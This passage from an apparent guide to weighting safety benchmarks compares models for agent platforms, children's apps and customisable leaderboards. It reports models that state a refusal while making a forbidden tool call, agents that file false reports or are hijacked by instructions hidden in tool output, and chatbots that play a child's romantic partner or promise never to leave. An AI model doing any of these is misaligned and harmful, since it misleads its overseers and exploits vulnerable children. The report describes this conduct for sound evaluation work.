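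Deception scores also depend on the setting, which a single universal score would hide. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, GPT-5.2 refused in writing while making a forbidden call in 7% of all runs with the safety reminder and in 28% with encouragement to use tools. DeepSeek tied with GPT-5.2 for the worst rate with the reminder, at 7%, but had the best rate with encouragement, at 1%. A low rate doesn't prove honesty, because a model that never refuses in writing would score 0% on this measure.

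A platform can check some of an agent's actions instead of taking them on trust. It can run the software tests itself and look in the payment system to see whether a refund went out. Unlike benchmarks, these checks record what the agent does for real customers. But they miss whatever the platform doesn't record, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that the logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

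Evidence that a model behaves worse outside tests should lower every deployer's confidence in its whole profile. Evaluators can weight ordinary dishonesty like any other criterion, but they should give it more weight when the platform has few independent ways to check an agent's reports.

### Permissions and human approval

The better model for an agent platform can depend on which tools the platform lets an agent use and which actions it requires a person to approve. For example, a platform might compare two hypothetical models, M and N, counting a hijacked action as 100 units of harm and a false report as 10.

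| Per 1,000 tasks | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked actions | 5 | 30 |
| False reports | 40 | 10 |
| Loss without approval | 900 | 3,100 |
| Loss if approval stops 95% of hijacked actions | 425 | 250 |

The platform should choose M, which resists attacks better, unless reviewers approve the agent's actions, in which case it should choose N, which reports more honestly. If g is the share of hijacked actions that get through, the two models' losses are equal when 500g + 400 = 3,000g + 100, or g = 12%. N is therefore the better choice if the reviewers catch more than 88% of the hijacked actions.

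Reviewers may miss a harmful action if they see only the agent's own description of it, because a dishonest or hijacked agent can describe it as routine. The platform should show them the actual tool call, including the recipient and the amount. Too many approval requests can also lead people to click through without reading, so it makes sense to require approval only for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

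Automatic controls can also narrow the gap between models. Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal details from the results. With the neutral prompt, it cut leaks of personal information by 31 percentage points for GLM-4.7 and by 6 for Claude, so Claude's advantage shrank by 25 points. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as without the software, so a platform that relies on blocking needs to cover every tool.

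Filters can also help with hidden instructions. In AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, the user's request is harmless and the attack is in the output of a tool. VentureBeat reports that two of Meta's filters, used together, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 is also about tenfold, though on a different test. Attackers who know about the filters may find ways around them.

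Strong controls also make it safer to use a model that acts more readily. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama made unsafe calls more often than Command R, which gives a platform without controls a reason to prefer Command R. But Llama also used tools for twice as many of the harmless requests, so it might be the better choice if the platform could reliably block the unsafe calls, although some of those harmless requests may not have needed a tool.

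If an agent can only read one customer's files and answer that customer, hidden instructions can distort its answer but can't make it send money or data to anyone else. The platform should therefore give the most weight to honest and accurate reports when choosing a model for it. An agent that reads messages from strangers and can also make payments needs a model that resists repeated attacks, even if its reports are slightly less reliable. A company that offers both products may need a separate ranking for each.

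## Choosing a model for a children's app

A children's app usually gives its model few tools, so most of the harm the model could do would come from what it says. Often the child hasn't asked for anything that a model should refuse. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, give the example of a child who asks how babies are made. A medically accurate answer may suit an adult but contain far more sexual detail than an eight-year-old needs.

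### What a test for adults misses

Most of the risks to children don't begin with a harmful request, so a test of harmful compliance would miss them.

| Concern | Example of a failure | Would a test of harmful compliance in adults catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Age-appropriate answers | Accurate but adult detail about sex | No, because the answer is fine for an adult |
| Emotional dependence | Promising a lonely child never to leave | No, because the child asked for nothing harmful |
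| Posing as a person | Claiming to have feelings for the child | No, for the same reason |
| Schoolwork | Writing a pupil's essay | No, because an adult may want a draft |
| Personal data | Accepting a child's address without a warning | Usually not, because such tests look for leaks about other people |
| Self-harm | Giving instructions | Yes, but a bare refusal would pass |

A bare refusal may not be enough for a child in distress. Jiao, Murali and colleagues argue in *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) that a child who gets a vague refusal may keep asking, while a clear warning and a suggestion to talk to an adult are more likely to stop the child. In the tests by Arif and colleagues, 83.8% of responses about self-harm contained a refusal without adequate guidance, and AILuminate would probably pass most of those responses.

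### KORA's ranking of 32 models

KORA is an open-source benchmark of how language models behave with children. It tests for 26 risks in each of three age groups. The benchmark describes children aged 7 to 9 as concrete thinkers who trust authority, those aged 10 to 12 as more subject to peer pressure, and those aged 13 to 17 as more independent but emotionally intense.

GPT-4o writes scenario ideas for every combination of risk and age, and KORA controls the mix of simulated children to keep it representative. A language model then plays the child in a multi-turn conversation with the model being tested. Another model reads the conversation and scores it 0, 1 or 2, where 0 is a failure.

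Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* covers nine providers and 25 risk categories. On average, a model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. Anthropic's six models had similar scores, with a median of 75%, and the weakest still beat OpenAI's median of 55%. OpenAI's models were up to 53 points apart, so a developer can't judge one of them by the company's median. Google, xAI and Mistral did worse, and Mistral's median was only 13%.

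Newer models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than GPT-5.2. Grok's scores fell by about 11 points over three consecutive releases. An app that switches to each new version automatically could therefore become less safe. The results stop at GPT-5.4, and KORA planned a second version of the benchmark for May 2026, so this ranking is a poor guide to the newest models.

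The best model also depends on what the app is for, so "children's app" may be too broad a use for one ranking. Scores were lowest for cognitive atrophy (14%), where a child leaves the thinking to the model, and academic dishonesty (16%). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73% on academic dishonesty, which would make it an obvious candidate for a homework app. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were near the top for online safety, which matters more in an app where children talk about people they meet online.

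Herlin also checked which behaviours went with a high overall score. How often a model suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult accounted for 77% of the variation in score between models. Part of this link may come from the grading, if the judge treats such a suggestion as a sign of a safe answer. Avoiding human-like behaviour accounted for only 1%, so a developer who doesn't want the app to pose as a friend would need to check that behaviour separately.

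### Comparison with general safety rankings

Herlin reports medians for providers and scores for only a few individual models, so the results can be compared with general rankings only by provider. The table uses two general Stanford benchmarks, HELM Safety and HELM AIR. The HELM Safety scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), and the HELM AIR scores come from the same series.

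| Provider | Model in the general tests | HELM Safety | HELM AIR | KORA median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 55% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 75% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | Lower than OpenAI |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | Lower than OpenAI |

Both the general rankings and KORA would steer a developer away from xAI. The general rankings are less useful for choosing among the top companies, because OpenAI leads slightly in them but trails by 20 points on KORA. These results aren't directly comparable, since each general score is for one model, while each KORA median covers several. GPT-5 itself could score well above or below OpenAI's KORA median.

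*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also lets us compare individual models, though the general ranking available for them is weaker. That ranking comes from EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, which gives preliminary scores for respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 79, GPT-5.5 scores 76 and GPT-5.4 scores 75. *CAREBench* found the same order on risks to children, but Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 7.0% of prompts, GPT-5.5 on 21.7% and GPT-5.4 on 58.0%. A developer who saw only the general scores might reasonably treat the two GPT models as equally safe.

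### CAREBench and the question of who is typing

CAREBench has 500 prompts in twelve categories of risk, and only four have a child as the user. Those four cover treating the AI as a person, emotional dependence on it, using it in place of a therapist, and serious mental illness. In the other eight, somebody wants help to harm a child, for example by impersonating a teacher or building a profile of a pupil. Developers of an app used only by young children should give those eight less weight, but the categories are still relevant to an app for teenagers, who can blackmail or harass one another.

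Claude Fable 5 had the lowest overall failure rate of seven models, at 2.3%. But in the four child-user categories, it failed on 26% of the therapist prompts, 17% of the prompts about dependence, and 7% in each of the other two. The plain average of these four rates is about 14%, six times the overall rate, so a developer who relied on the overall rate would greatly underestimate failures in the conversations that matter most for a children's app. Fable may still be the best choice, since GPT-5.5 failed on 56% of the prompts about treating AI as a person and 44% of those about dependence.

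The ranking also depends on whether evaluators count every failure or only the severe ones. The judges score each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (illegal or openly helpful to abusers). Taking scores of 4 or more as severe, the published counts give these rates:

| Model | All failures | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 33.1% | 25% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 33.6% | 14% |
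| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% | 10% |

Grok, Kimi and GPT-5.4 are in reverse order in the last column. GPT-5.4 often refused a request and then offered a safer alternative that the judges considered too useful to an abuser. For example, it refused to help find isolated children on a Minecraft server but gave advice on running a server safely. Grok was weakest in the categories where the user was a child, and it often played a romantic partner in them. GPT-5.4 would probably be the better choice for a children's app, despite its much higher failure rate.

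This may also be why GPT-5.4 did well on parts of KORA, where the simulated user is always a child. The benchmarks also treat refusals differently. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested a dummy model that answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request", and the judges accepted 99.9% of its responses. Arif and colleagues would mark down many such answers for offering no support.

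### The effect of the system prompt

Arif and colleagues built KIDBench to test 13 models on questions from children aged 7 to 11. Its 500 basic prompts cover ten categories, including bullying, family, school and online privacy. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on content safety, age-appropriateness, emotional support, moral guidance, boundary-setting and cultural fit.

The researchers asked each question in three ways. In one version, nothing showed that the user was a child. In another, they added a hint, such as a mention of a friend at school. In the third, they left the question as it was but told the model in the system prompt that it was answering a child aged 7 to 11.

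Hints raised the models' scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. On average, models scored 1.67 points higher with a stated age than without hints. The best and worst models were only 0.57 points apart without hints, so a one-sentence instruction made about three times as much difference as the choice of model. Every model scored over 3.8 with the instruction, while the best score without it was 3.31.

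If all models had gained equally, their order would have stayed the same. But suppose that two models both score 3.0 without hints and that one gains 8.6% from a hint while the other gains 46.8%. Their new scores are 3.3 and 4.4. In general, model B overtakes model A when:

(B's gain − A's gain) > (A's original score − B's original score)

On KIDBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked first without hints, with 3.31, but Qwen-3.6-27B ranked first with a stated age, at 4.98, followed by DeepSeek, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Mini at 4.87. Since Qwen scored no more than 3.31 without hints, it must have gained at least 1.67 points, more than DeepSeek did.

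A children's app will almost always have a system prompt that mentions the users' age, so a ranking of models tested without one can put the wrong model first. Here the mistake would matter little, because with such a prompt the leading models are only 0.11 points apart and close to the maximum score. The judge was also a DeepSeek model, which could have contributed to DeepSeek's lead in the ranking without the prompt.

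KORA's results support this. Herlin reports that every model scored higher when told the child's age, by 26 points on average. If the published medians come from the test without that information, a typical Anthropic model at 75% could gain at most 25 points. Lower-scoring models must then have gained more, and the gaps between providers must have narrowed. *MinorBench* also found that six models' compliance with child-safety rules varied substantially across system prompts.

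Telling a model that the user is a child doesn't fix every safety problem. Herlin writes that the biggest gains came in the areas where models were weakest, but psychological and emotional safety rose by only 14 points, compared with 27 for online safety. The group apgard adapted KORA to test 18 models on young people's mental health and also found that all of them improved. But scores stayed low for some problems, such as requests to hide signs of self-harm, even when the models had this information.

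Answer quality also tended to fall from one question to the next when Arif and colleagues had a model play a child who asked five in a row. Stating the child's age raised the scores but didn't significantly slow the decline, which came mainly from more stock refusals and less emotional support. Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B declined most, while the leading models were fairly stable. Asking several questions in a row can therefore distinguish models that score nearly the same on single questions.

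The app's language also matters. Scores were significantly lower for questions in Urdu than in English, especially with some of the smaller models, but the difference between Hindi and English wasn't significant.

### Engaging or suitable for children?

Developers want children to enjoy an app and come back to it, but *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that this may conflict with giving them suitable answers. It tested 47 models on 1,283 prompts for three age groups, from infancy to 18, and scored the answers on six measures. More interactive models tended to give less age-appropriate answers (Spearman correlation of −0.48), though interactivity had almost no relation to safety (0.12).

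A developer who gives interactivity a large weight when choosing a model for a companion app would therefore tend to pick less suitable models. The developer could avoid this by setting a minimum for age-appropriateness and choosing the most engaging model that meets it. But the correlation of −0.48 is only moderate, so some models should do reasonably well on both.

The same study also supports a single ranking. In a statistical analysis, one underlying factor, which combines safety, risk prevention and related measures, explained 90% of the variation in scores, and interactivity accounted for most of the rest. The models ranged from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, and the smallest were poor at nearly everything, which makes the measures look more closely related than they might among models a developer would seriously consider. Llama 2 7B came first, so the ranking is out of date.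 It is also unclear who scored the answers, because Xing and colleagues write in one place that the model Qwen-2.5 did and in another that child psychologists did.

### Ranking models and ranking products

Parents choose an app, which adds a system prompt, filters, a personality, age checks and parental controls to the underlying model. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* covers 11 such apps. The testers used the same kinds of scenario, simulated child and judge as in the model ranking, but ran the conversations through each app's real interface with its default settings. They also made 22 checks of each app's sign-up process, settings and privacy policy, and combined the results of both parts into a grade from A to E.

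No app got an A, and only one got a B. The judge gave a failing grade to 47% of the 1,144 conversations. Seven apps coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties, and ten accepted a child's full name, address and school routine without a warning. The apps' settings looked safer than their conversations, so a parent who read only the list of safety features would overestimate how safe the apps are.

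A model ranking can't reveal some of these problems. Eight apps had no proper way for a child to report abuse to an authority that could act, which has nothing to do with the model. Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia a helpline number that had been disconnected since 2023. A developer could prevent that by keeping an up-to-date list of numbers outside the model.

The grades are too coarse for close comparisons. Each app had 104 conversations, so a failure rate of 47% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and most apps were clustered near the middle. Each risk had only four conversations, so an app that failed two of them could have a true failure rate from 7% to 93% for that risk.

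A mode for young users can also make a product better in one way and worse in another. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns for children's safety online, tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. According to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the new mode refused sexual role-play but still talked to teenagers like a friend. Psychiatrists judged that 201 of the test prompts called for a crisis response. The share of these prompts that got a helpline number fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

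The testers also linked a dozen teenagers' accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent got an alert. OpenAI objects that the alerts take several hours to become active after the accounts are linked. The testers reply that OpenAI had confirmed beforehand that the features were fully launched, according to Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT for Teens deemed ‘unacceptable risk’ to children*. No test of the model itself would cover these alerts.

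Common Sense Media gave the product its worst rating, "unacceptable". It doesn't average its scores, because strong results in some areas could hide failures that might lead to a death. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* says that a severe harm decides the overall rating if it happens often enough. This works much like a floor, although staff and advisers also use their judgement in setting the final rating. Common Sense Media's testing institute gets some of its money from companies whose products it rates, including the OpenAI Foundation.

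In an earlier set of ratings, *Google's Gemini AI reportedly unsafe for teens despite guardrails* (Shrivastava, 2025) lists Claude as a "minimal" risk and Gemini's versions for children and teenagers as "high". People could easily mistake these product ratings for ratings of the models. The Claude product was for adults, so a developer can't assume that a companion for ten-year-olds would be equally safe just because it runs on the same model.

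### A developer that changed provider

Developers can run KORA on their own apps as well as on bare models. Herlin writes in *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer* that the makers of an app called Pebble changed model provider after seeing their results, then revised the system prompt and ran the test again. Another company, Skolon, is adding KORA scores to its app so that users can see them when they choose a model.

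These are KORA's own accounts of its influence. Herlin doesn't give Pebble's scores before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much of any improvement came from the new model and how much from the new prompt. Pebble could have separated the two effects by testing both models with both prompts. If the old model had done well enough with the new prompt, Pebble wouldn't have needed to change provider.

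MyDD.ai, another developer, scored 88.3% overall and over 95% for sexual content, online safety and bias, but only 61.9% for developmental risk, which includes giving children answers instead of guiding them towards one. The company's chief executive called the low score a blind spot. For a tutoring app, that score may be the most important.

### Simulated children and automated judges

For ethical reasons, none of these benchmarks uses conversations with real children. Instead, adults or language models write what a child would say. Three people checked 100 questions from KIDBench's simulated child and found 70% clearly childlike, 26% childlike with minor problems and 4% not childlike. No young people have checked apgard's simulated children, and the group considers its 7-to-9-year-olds the least convincing because children that age seldom bring up mental health directly.

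Children differ in personality and interests. Standard safety tests tend to overlook this variation, so Rath, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) designed simulated users with a range of both. Even a realistic simulated child talks to the model for only a few turns, so these tests can miss the dependence on a chatbot that a real child may develop over several months.

Automated judges can favour certain models. In CAREBench, Claude Opus 4.6 is both a contestant and the main judge. The combined score for a response is:

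s = 0.7 × Opus 4.6 + 0.25 × GPT-5.4 + 0.05 × Gemini 3.1 Pro

A response fails if s is 1.7 or more. A 2 from Opus fails a response even if the other two judges give it a 1, but a 3 from GPT-5.4 alone does not. Opus is a Claude model, and the two Claude models came first and second, so readers should be cautious about the ranking. However, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human ratings, and the judges agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another. When one response passed and the other failed, people preferred the passing response 89.3% of the time. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the models.

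Agreement with parents is also a limited standard for a judge, since two parents who rated the same responses disagreed on 22% of them. KIDBench's judge hasn't been compared directly with expert scores. Judges can also give high scores to advice that is usually good but sometimes dangerous, such as sending a child to a parent, which was the best predictor of a high KORA score. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 responses to children whose parent or relative might be harming them. In 24.6% of these, the model told the child to turn to a parent or family member without qualification.

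Sensible weights are hard to choose because nobody outside the AI companies knows how often each of these situations comes up. Herlin has asked the companies to share anonymised data on how children use their models. A developer whose app already has users could start with its own records and, with parents' consent, check whether the simulated conversations resemble the real ones.

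## Leaderboards that let deployers choose the criteria or weights

Four leaderboards let deployers apply their own priorities to published scores, but they differ in how much they leave to the deployer. QCRI built aiXamine as a research platform. Microsoft ranks models from the catalogue of Foundry, its service for building AI applications. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, grades models in RiskRubric. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, publishes Model Trust Scores.

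| Leaderboard | Who sets the weights | What a deployer can choose |
|---|---|---|
| aiXamine | The user, who can start from six ready-made profiles | The weight of every criterion |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Which ranking or chart to read |
| RiskRubric | CSA | Which of six sub-ratings to read beside the grade |
| Credo AI | Credo AI, separately for each use | The industry or use |

### How the four designs work

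Weights in aiXamine are relative. The documentation gives the example of a profile that weights hallucination at 3.0 and code security at 0.3. If the other seven criteria stay at 1.0, the weights add up to 10.3, so hallucination gets 29% of the total weight and code security gets 3%. A weight of 0 removes a criterion. Users can see the weights in the six ready-made profiles and copy them as a starting point.

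Deployers can also leave out individual tests, such as the Enron email test, which accounted for nearly all of GPT-4o's privacy lead over GPT-5. The platform was publicly available when Deniz and colleagues published their study in August 2026.

Microsoft's guide to Foundry describes how users can sort models by safety, quality, cost or speed, plot quality against one of the other three, and compare up to three models side by side. It doesn't mention letting users weight these criteria. The safety ranking uses HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on seven subjects, from cybercrime to harassment.

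In *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, Liu (2025) recommended this ranking for healthcare, education and finance, and introduced five "scenario" leaderboards alongside it. The scenarios are criteria rather than uses. Three cover parts of HarmBench, one tests whether a model recognises hate speech, and one measures what it knows about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. None covers keeping patients' records private, which would matter to a clinic.

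In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex led Microsoft Foundry's leaderboards for quality and GPT-5 Pro led for safety, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Shortly After Debut, GPT-5.3-Codex Dominates Microsoft Foundry AI Model Leaderboard* (2026). Microsoft still labels the leaderboards a preview.

RiskRubric grades each model from A to F. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) lists the six "pillars" behind the grade, each with its own sub-rating: transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. At launch, the project tested each model with more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial prompts. The Cloud Security Alliance runs the project with the companies Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma. According to the Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025), they score every model daily.

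The Cloud Security Alliance is changing its weights. It plans to drop reputation, which mixed up the vendor's record with the model's behaviour, and add "excessive agency", meaning whether a system stays within its scope. Security falls from 25% to 20%, reliability and privacy fall from 20% to 16%, and transparency and safety rise from 15% to 16%. These figures imply that reputation counted for 5% and excessive agency will count for 16%. A model's grade could change even if its behaviour doesn't. The new weights make sense for an agent platform, but a clinic whose assistant has no tools will get a grade that depends partly on a risk it doesn't face.

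The project is active. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), published in June, covers models, agents, and the servers that connect models to tools.

Credo AI first rules out models that don't meet a deployer's essential requirements, such as running on the deployer's own servers or keeping customer data out of training. The remaining models get scores for capability, safety, affordability and speed, as well as an overall score (Shattuck, 2025, *Which Models Work Best for Your Enterprise AI Use Case*). For capability and safety, Credo AI weights each benchmark by its relevance to the use.

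Such requirements can exclude so many models that there is nothing left to rank. In Credo AI's table, only IBM's Granite 3.0 meets the requirement for "clean" training data, which means data in the public domain or specifically licensed.

The relevance weights are less convincing. In its published explanations, Credo AI rates MASK, the honesty benchmark, as highly or extremely relevant to drug safety monitoring, tutoring, contract analysis and property valuation. These explanations may cover only the highest ratings. But if a benchmark gets about the same weight for every use, it can't make the rankings differ between uses. The newest models in Credo AI's public table are Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4. The company planned to move the scores into its paid platform, and it is unclear whether it still updates them.

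### What a weight means

Credo AI observes that most companies choose among the models that no other model dominates. In aiXamine's top 20, this rule excludes only Qwen3.5-4B, which a larger Qwen model equals or beats on all nine criteria. Deployers need weights to choose among the other 19.

People often read a weight as a statement of importance, so that 20% on privacy and 20% on safety alignment would mean that both matter equally. In a weighted sum, the weight is actually the value of one point on that criterion. How much the criterion affects the ranking also depends on how far apart the models are:

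Influence of criterion i = wᵢ × (best score − worst score)

In aiXamine's top 20, privacy scores span 42.7 points and safety alignment scores span 14.1. With equal weights of 1/9, the gap between the best and worst models on privacy accounts for 4.7 points of the total score, compared with 1.6 for safety alignment, so privacy has about three times the influence. The corresponding figures are 5.8 points for jailbreak resistance and 1.0 for unusual writing styles.

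Equal weights are therefore not neutral. An evaluator could instead rescale each criterion so that the worst of the 20 models gets 0 and the best gets 100. With equal weights on the rescaled scores, Gemini 3 would beat GPT-5 by 75.1 to 74.3, and Claude-4.5 would fall from fourth place to eighth. Claude-4.5 would get 0 for adversarial robustness because it has the lowest score, although that score is only 15.6 points below the best.

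Rescaling also affects the weighting. It makes a 9-point gap on writing styles count as much as a 52-point gap on jailbreak resistance, which few deployers would want.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is a way of choosing weights that takes the spans into account. Instead of asking how important privacy is, it asks how much it would be worth to move from the worst available privacy score to the best. The deployer gives 100 points to the most valuable of these moves, or swings, and rates the others against it. If vᵢ is the value of the swing on criterion i and rᵢ is the span of the scores, the weight is:

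wᵢ = (vᵢ / rᵢ) / Σ(vⱼ / rⱼ)

Suppose that a clinic considers only three of aiXamine's criteria and values the swings at 100, 80 and 60.

| Criterion | Worst to best | Value of the swing | Value per point | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 48.4 to 91.1 | 100 | 2.34 | 24% |
| Hallucination | 58.4 to 83.9 | 80 | 3.14 | 32% |
| Safety alignment | 85.2 to 99.3 | 60 | 4.26 | 44% |

Safety alignment gets the largest weight, although the clinic values its swing least, because its 60 points of value are spread over only 14 points of score. If the clinic had entered 100, 80 and 60 into aiXamine as weights, privacy would have had five times the influence of safety alignment, even though the clinic valued the privacy swing less than twice as much as the safety alignment swing.

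The answers apply only to the models under consideration. If the clinic narrows its list to GPT-5, Claude-4.5 and GPT-4o, safety alignment spans just 1.9 points, so the value of that swing should fall from 60 to about 8. Keeping the value at 60 would make safety alignment count seven times too much. The method also assumes that every point on a criterion is worth the same. That may be wrong for a clinic that sees little difference between privacy scores of 50 and 60 but a large one between 90 and 100.

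### Weighting by severity of harm

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, chose weights by a different principle. They tested eight models for unfair treatment of different groups in nine kinds of application, and weighted the results by how much harm a biased answer could do:

- Severe harm has a weight of 3. It covers medicine, law, recruitment and mental health, where the damage may be irreversible.
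- Moderate harm has a weight of 2. It covers education, recommendations and translation, where disadvantages build up over time but are easier to reverse.
- Mild harm has a weight of 1. It covers news summaries and general chatbots, whose users can usually turn to other sources.

A group's share of the score also depends on how many datasets it has. Six of the twelve datasets are in the severe group and three are in each of the others, so the weights add up to 6 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 27. Severe harms make up 18/27, or 67%, of the total score. They would make up 50% even if every dataset had the same weight. Medicine has two datasets and law has one, so medicine counts for twice as much as law, although each dataset has a weight of 3.

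The severity weights that Mekky and colleagues use may be right, but their results don't show that the weights make much difference to the ranking. They argue that the weights change it substantially, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place, but their "unweighted" column matches each model's score on a single dataset, the bias test BBQ, instead of the average of its twelve scores. The true averages give nearly the same order as the severity weights, with a Kendall's tau of 0.86. Only two pairs of neighbours change places, and GPT-4.1 is fifth either way.

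There is also no evidence for the exact ratio. NOHARM, the medical test, counts a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are value judgements and that hospitals, schools and regulators could reasonably choose others. They rate translation as moderate but say it would be severe in a medical setting. Severity weights are most useful to an evaluator who wants one number for many uses, since a clinic can look directly at the medical scores.

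### A floor on jailbreak resistance

Suppose a clinic gives privacy 30% of the weight in aiXamine and divides the rest equally among the other eight criteria, giving each 8.75%. Because its chatbot will be open to the public, the clinic also requires a jailbreak resistance score of at least 70.

| Model | Privacy | Jailbreak resistance | Weighted score | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.1 | 51.4 | 80.8 | No |
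| Claude-4.5 | 78.7 | 98.5 | 79.7 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 79.2 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 51.8 | 78.6 | No |
| GPT-120B | 76.9 | 91.9 | 78.3 | Yes |

GPT-4o has the highest total, but its privacy score offsets its poor resistance to jailbreaks. With the floor, Claude-4.5 comes first. It scores 1.1 points lower than GPT-4o on the clinic's own scale but 47 points higher on jailbreak resistance.

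The exact minimum score hardly matters, because any value from 52 to 98 would exclude GPT-4o and keep Claude-4.5. Raising it from 70 to 71 would also exclude Gemini 3, which scored 70.3, but Gemini 3 wasn't close to winning.

Raising the weight on jailbreak resistance from 8.75% to 11%, while keeping privacy at 30%, would also put Claude-4.5 ahead. But that small adjustment could stop working as soon as a model with better privacy came out. A floor makes the requirement explicit and applies it to every future model.

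aiXamine's documentation doesn't describe floors, but aiXamine's users can download the table and remove any model that falls short. Liu suggests a similar use for Foundry's chart of quality against safety, which is to set a safety threshold and take the best model that meets it.

### Why publish a profile?

A deployer usually knows more about its users than an evaluator does. A clinic, for example, knows whether patients or only staff will use its assistant, and therefore how much jailbreaks matter. Microsoft and CSA set their weights without knowing this, and Credo AI knows only the general type of use. This is a reason to let deployers choose the criteria or weights, but it is a weaker one when a bad choice would mainly hurt people outside the deployment, whose interests the deployer has less reason to consider.

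A profile also shows trade-offs that an overall score hides. Claude-3.5 and Phi-4 both score 75.1 overall in aiXamine, but Claude-3.5 is 16.5 points better on hallucination, while Phi-4 is 19.1 points better at answering harmless requests. A company building a research tool could reasonably choose a different model from one building a customer chatbot.

Finally, one set of tests can serve many deployers. Testing a model with aiXamine takes one to two days, but applying new weights takes only a little arithmetic. Profiles therefore take much less work than separate tests for every use, as long as the general tests measure something the deployer cares about.

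### Weights chosen to justify a decision

Letting deployers choose the weights can also make a biased choice look objective. A company that wants to keep its current supplier, or whose managers have already picked a model, can adjust the weights until the model it prefers wins. The table shows how easy this is with aiXamine's scores. It lists the winner among the top 20 models when one criterion gets 30% of the weight and the other eight share the rest equally.

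| Criterion with 30% | Winner | Score | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | GPT-4o | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Jailbreak resistance | Claude-4.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Over-refusal | Gemini 3 | 83.5 | 83.1 |

GPT-5 ranks first when the weights are equal. A clinic could justify any of these four choices, since privacy, security and helpfulness all matter to it.

Floors can be abused in the same way. Changing only the weight on privacy would never put Claude-4.5 first, because GPT-5 leads at low weights and GPT-4o at high ones. Claude-4.5 ranks first because of the floor on jailbreak resistance. The clinic in the example had a good reason for that floor, but someone who preferred Claude-4.5 could have set the same one after seeing the results.

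The best protection is to fix and publish the weights and floors before seeing the scores. A company using a public leaderboard may have already seen them, but it can still commit to weights and floors before the next round of models comes out. It can also ask colleagues who haven't seen the table to set the weights. This can work even with swing weighting, which requires knowing the best and worst scores, because the colleagues can see the two ends of each range without the models' names.

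Publishing the weights also lets customers and regulators recalculate the result and ask, for example, why the deployer of a homework app gave 30% of the weight to privacy and almost none to over-refusal.

### Small firms and default profiles

Credo AI says most organisations lack the expertise to run their own evaluations. Many of them will find it just as hard to choose nine weights, and a firm that chooses carelessly could end up with a worse model than if it had followed a general grade.

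Default profiles let deployers use a ranking without setting the weights themselves. A small clinic can use aiXamine's healthcare profile unchanged, or look up its use case in Credo AI's list. The evaluator still chooses the weights, but for a stated purpose, and aiXamine users can inspect and change them.

Default weights are useful only if they fit the deployer's use, and aiXamine has no profile for children's apps or agent platforms. Firms without a suitable profile should probably start with equal weights, which were a much safer guide in the aiXamine study than a ranking made for a different use.

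### Criteria that nobody measured

Deployers can't weight a criterion that the leaderboard leaves out, even if it matters to them. aiXamine doesn't test for deception, Foundry's safety rankings don't test for privacy, and RiskRubric had no pillar for agents that exceed their authority until this year's revision. A long list of adjustable weights can make such gaps easier to overlook because it looks complete.

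It is possible to estimate how much a gap matters. Suppose that the missing criterion deserves a weight of u and that one model leads by d points on everything else. The other model would still be the better choice if its lead on the missing criterion were greater than:

d(1 − u) / u

In the earlier example, the agent platform gave honesty, the missing criterion, a weight of 0.6. A deficit of 5 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 3.3 points in honesty could cancel a model's 5-point lead on every measured criterion. If the missing criterion deserved just 5% of the weight, the deficit would have to be 95 points. The agent platform should therefore run its own honesty test before it uses the table, while a deployer whose missing criterion has little weight can reasonably ignore the gap.

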